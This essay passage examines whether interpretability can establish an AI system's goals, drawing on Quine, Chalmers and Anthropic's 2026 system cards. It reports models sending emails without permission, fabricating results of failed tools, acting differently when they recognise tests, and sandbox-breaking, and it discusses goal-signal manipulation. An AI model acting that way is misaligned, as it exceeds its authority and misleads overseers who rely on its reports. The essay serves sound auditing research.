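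A change of ontology could separate the complement reading from the ordinary one, but only if the interpreter keeps the old proxy function. If the system stops believing in scattered objects such as the universe minus a rabbit, it still values rabbits on the ordinary reading but seems to have nothing left to value on the complement reading. The interpreter can make the readings agree again by choosing a new proxy function for the new ontology.

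One way to avoid ontological crises is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about effects on the world, and an agent might manipulate any signal that stands in for those effects. In the rabbit case, the approach would mean deliberately giving the system a goal about rabbit-appearances.

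### When translations of whole sentences conflict

Quine also held a stronger thesis about translation, which he considered more serious and controversial than the inscrutability of reference. He claimed that two schemes of translation could both fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, yet give the same sentence translations with different truth conditions. The schemes would compensate by translating other sentences differently. Proxy functions, by contrast, never change the truth conditions of a whole sentence. If this thesis about translation holds for AI systems, two equally good interpretations could attribute goals that rank the same outcomes differently.

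Decision theory suggests how this might work. Suppose a system must either plant clover or dig burrows, and how many rabbits survive depends on whether the next year is dry or wet. On the "equal value" interpretation, the system assigns a dry year a probability of 0.5 and every rabbit a value of 1. On the "dry-year" interpretation, it assigns a dry year a probability of 0.25, and a rabbit a value of 2 in a dry year and ⅔ in a wet one.

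| Policy | Rabbits if dry | Rabbits if wet | Expected value, "equal value" | Expected value, "dry-year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant clover | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Dig burrows | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

For clover, the dry-year interpretation gives 0.25 × 2 × 10 + 0.75 × ⅔ × 2 = 5 + 1 = 6. Both interpretations give every policy the same value, because the probability of each kind of year multiplied by the value of a rabbit in that year is always 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from the system's choices between policies which interpretation is right. But the interpretations rank some outcomes differently. Ten rabbits in a wet year are better than six in a dry year on the equal-value interpretation, but worse on the dry-year interpretation, where their values are about 6.7 and 12.

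The disagreement would matter if the system gained control over the weather, since it might then give up some rabbits to secure a dry year. An auditor could try to settle the disagreement in advance by looking for an internal state that tracks the probability of a dry year and comparing it with weather forecasts. Quine could reply that the auditor must interpret this state too, and that a rival interpretation could adjust its meaning.

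The example falls short of Quine's thesis, which requires rival interpretations that agree on what the system would do in every possible situation, including one where it controlled the weather. Quine also gave no general method for constructing rival translations of sentences, as proxy functions do for reference. An auditor therefore has less reason to accept this thesis than the inscrutability of reference, though it would do more damage to her audit if true.

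### Why content is not yet a value

Even if the auditor knew what the rabbit feature referred to, she would not know whether the system valued rabbits. As Chalmers pointed out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" can occur in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". She would need to know the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, such as belief, desire or supposition. In one of Chalmers's examples, a system represents that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group. The system may believe that this happens or have the goal of making it happen.

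With current methods, researchers can learn more about a model's concepts than about its attitudes. Chalmers describes how Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined several probes to read whole propositions from a language model. One probe identified names, another identified countries, and a third matched the names to the countries, which let the researchers recover propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. This progress from concepts to propositions does not extend easily to goals. To train a probe for a belief-like state, a researcher needs examples in which she knows whether the proposition is true. A probe for goals would require independent information about the system's goals, which is what she is trying to find out. Models with planted objectives could supply some of this information.

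A goal may also be inactive when the auditor looks. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a network encodes in its activations, from stored ones, which it encodes in its weights. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Similarly, a system could have a goal that appears in its activations only when a situation makes it relevant.

Behaviour helps to distinguish goals from beliefs. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Attributing a goal therefore requires assumptions about the system's beliefs, and in the clover example a change in the assumed beliefs made up for a change in the attributed goal.

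### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers suggests thought logging as a long-term aim for this research. A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system's algorithm, perhaps with relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move and then makes it.

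A complete log is probably impossible. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. The log would have to leave most of these out, for example by recording only active attitudes. Chalmers would also like it to include the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. An auditor with such a log could look up the system's goals.

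*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, argues that there may be no unique log. Under interpretivism, a system has whatever attitudes make the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, and several incompatible sets may do this equally well. The contents of a log would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made, and the log would be a useful way of thinking about the system rather than a record of facts about it. The abstract says this can be avoided by rejecting interpretivism or by justifying constraints on rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave one set of attitudes.

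The objection is strongest when the competing logs imply different rankings of outcomes. If one log records the equal-value interpretation and the other the dry-year interpretation, the auditor needs to know which is correct. She can use either log when one records a goal about rabbits and the other a goal about their complements, because both goals rank outcomes the same way.

Requiring stricter rationality would not settle the second case, because the system maximises expected value perfectly on both interpretations. The interpreter would need a more specific constraint, such as that the system's probabilities fit its evidence or that it does not care about the weather for its own sake. The first seems reasonable for a well-trained system, but the second assumes part of what the auditor wants to find out.

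Rejecting interpretivism seems more promising. Chalmers does not rely on it and lists it as only one of several theories of content. But he thinks that information alone works poorly for abstract concepts and that theories based on use often leave much indeterminate. Until someone has a better theory, different researchers could produce different logs from the same network.

### What Anthropic's system cards claim

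AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and how it was tested. In documents from 2026, Anthropic makes claims about its models' goals based partly on evidence from inside the models. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic "experimented with" interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

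In the accompanying risk report, Anthropic concluded that the assessment had found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and that the results ruled out such goals with "high but not perfect confidence". A few months earlier, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) had been only "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to decide the matter by studying the model alone, so it combined internal evidence with evidence from the model's training, capabilities and behaviour.

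Inscrutability of reference hardly affects a claim that a model has no dangerous goals, because a compensated reading of a dangerous goal is just as dangerous as the ordinary reading. Separable readings are a bigger problem. Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager, for example sending emails without permission, and thought that "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" explained this well. On a rival reading, the model's goal is to make tasks look complete. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. This seems to fit the rival reading better, although the model could also have invented a result to get on with the rest of the task.

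In April, Anthropic wrote of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals", at least none that would raise the main risks Anthropic was assessing. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card's analysis of the model's internals, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. One of these features, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

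This latent might represent wrongdoing as a topic, or it might represent the model's own action as wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the model a story in which somebody else empties the files. If the latent is just as active, the topic reading becomes more likely. Neither reading would show what the model was trying to achieve, so the latent is better evidence that something in the transcript is worth checking than that the model has a particular goal.

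Later documents are somewhat more cautious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, where incidents had been discovered, and not to a new finding about their internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

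Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic again judged the risk to be low for the models it released in November. But Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

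The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the misalignment risk is low, but calls Anthropic's risk judgements "a function of vibes". He asks what score on the biological tests would have changed the verdict. One could also ask what result would have counted against a claim that a model has no dangerous goals, since the claim is more informative if readers know this.

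### What an honest audit finding could look like

Barez and colleagues discuss a related problem with negative findings. Researchers often study a simpler model that imitates the network, such as a sparse autoencoder, but the imitation may work differently inside. If they find no mechanism for deception in the imitation, the original network may still have one.

Auditors could report goals just as carefully by listing the readings they have excluded, the tests they used to exclude them and the readings that remain. The table shows how such a report might look for the rabbit system, using invented results.

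| Reading of the goal | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms of rabbit | 40 choices between many light rabbits and a few heavy ones with a greater total weight | Excluded: the system chose the light rabbits 39 times |
| Number of rabbit-appearances | 40 choices between live rabbits and a larger number of photographs or decoys | Excluded for photographs and decoys, but not tested with moving robots |
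| Rabbits during tests, something else otherwise | The same choices, with features for recognising tests suppressed | Remains: the system may recognise tests in other ways |
| Rabbits, including simulated ones | None so far | Remains |
| Number of rabbits | All of the above | Remains, and fits every result |
| Number of things that are the universe minus a rabbit | None possible | Remains, but ranks every outcome as "number of rabbits" does |

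This finding shows where more work would help. Offering the system moving robots or simulated rabbits could rule out another reading, but experiments on complements are not worth running. The finding should also state what the system knew about the world during the tests, because the system's goal may extend in unexpected ways when it learns more.

For Opus 4.6, a finding of this kind would list both "completing assigned tasks" and "making assigned tasks look complete". It would then state how many times a tool failed during testing, how often the model reported the failure, and how often it made up a result.
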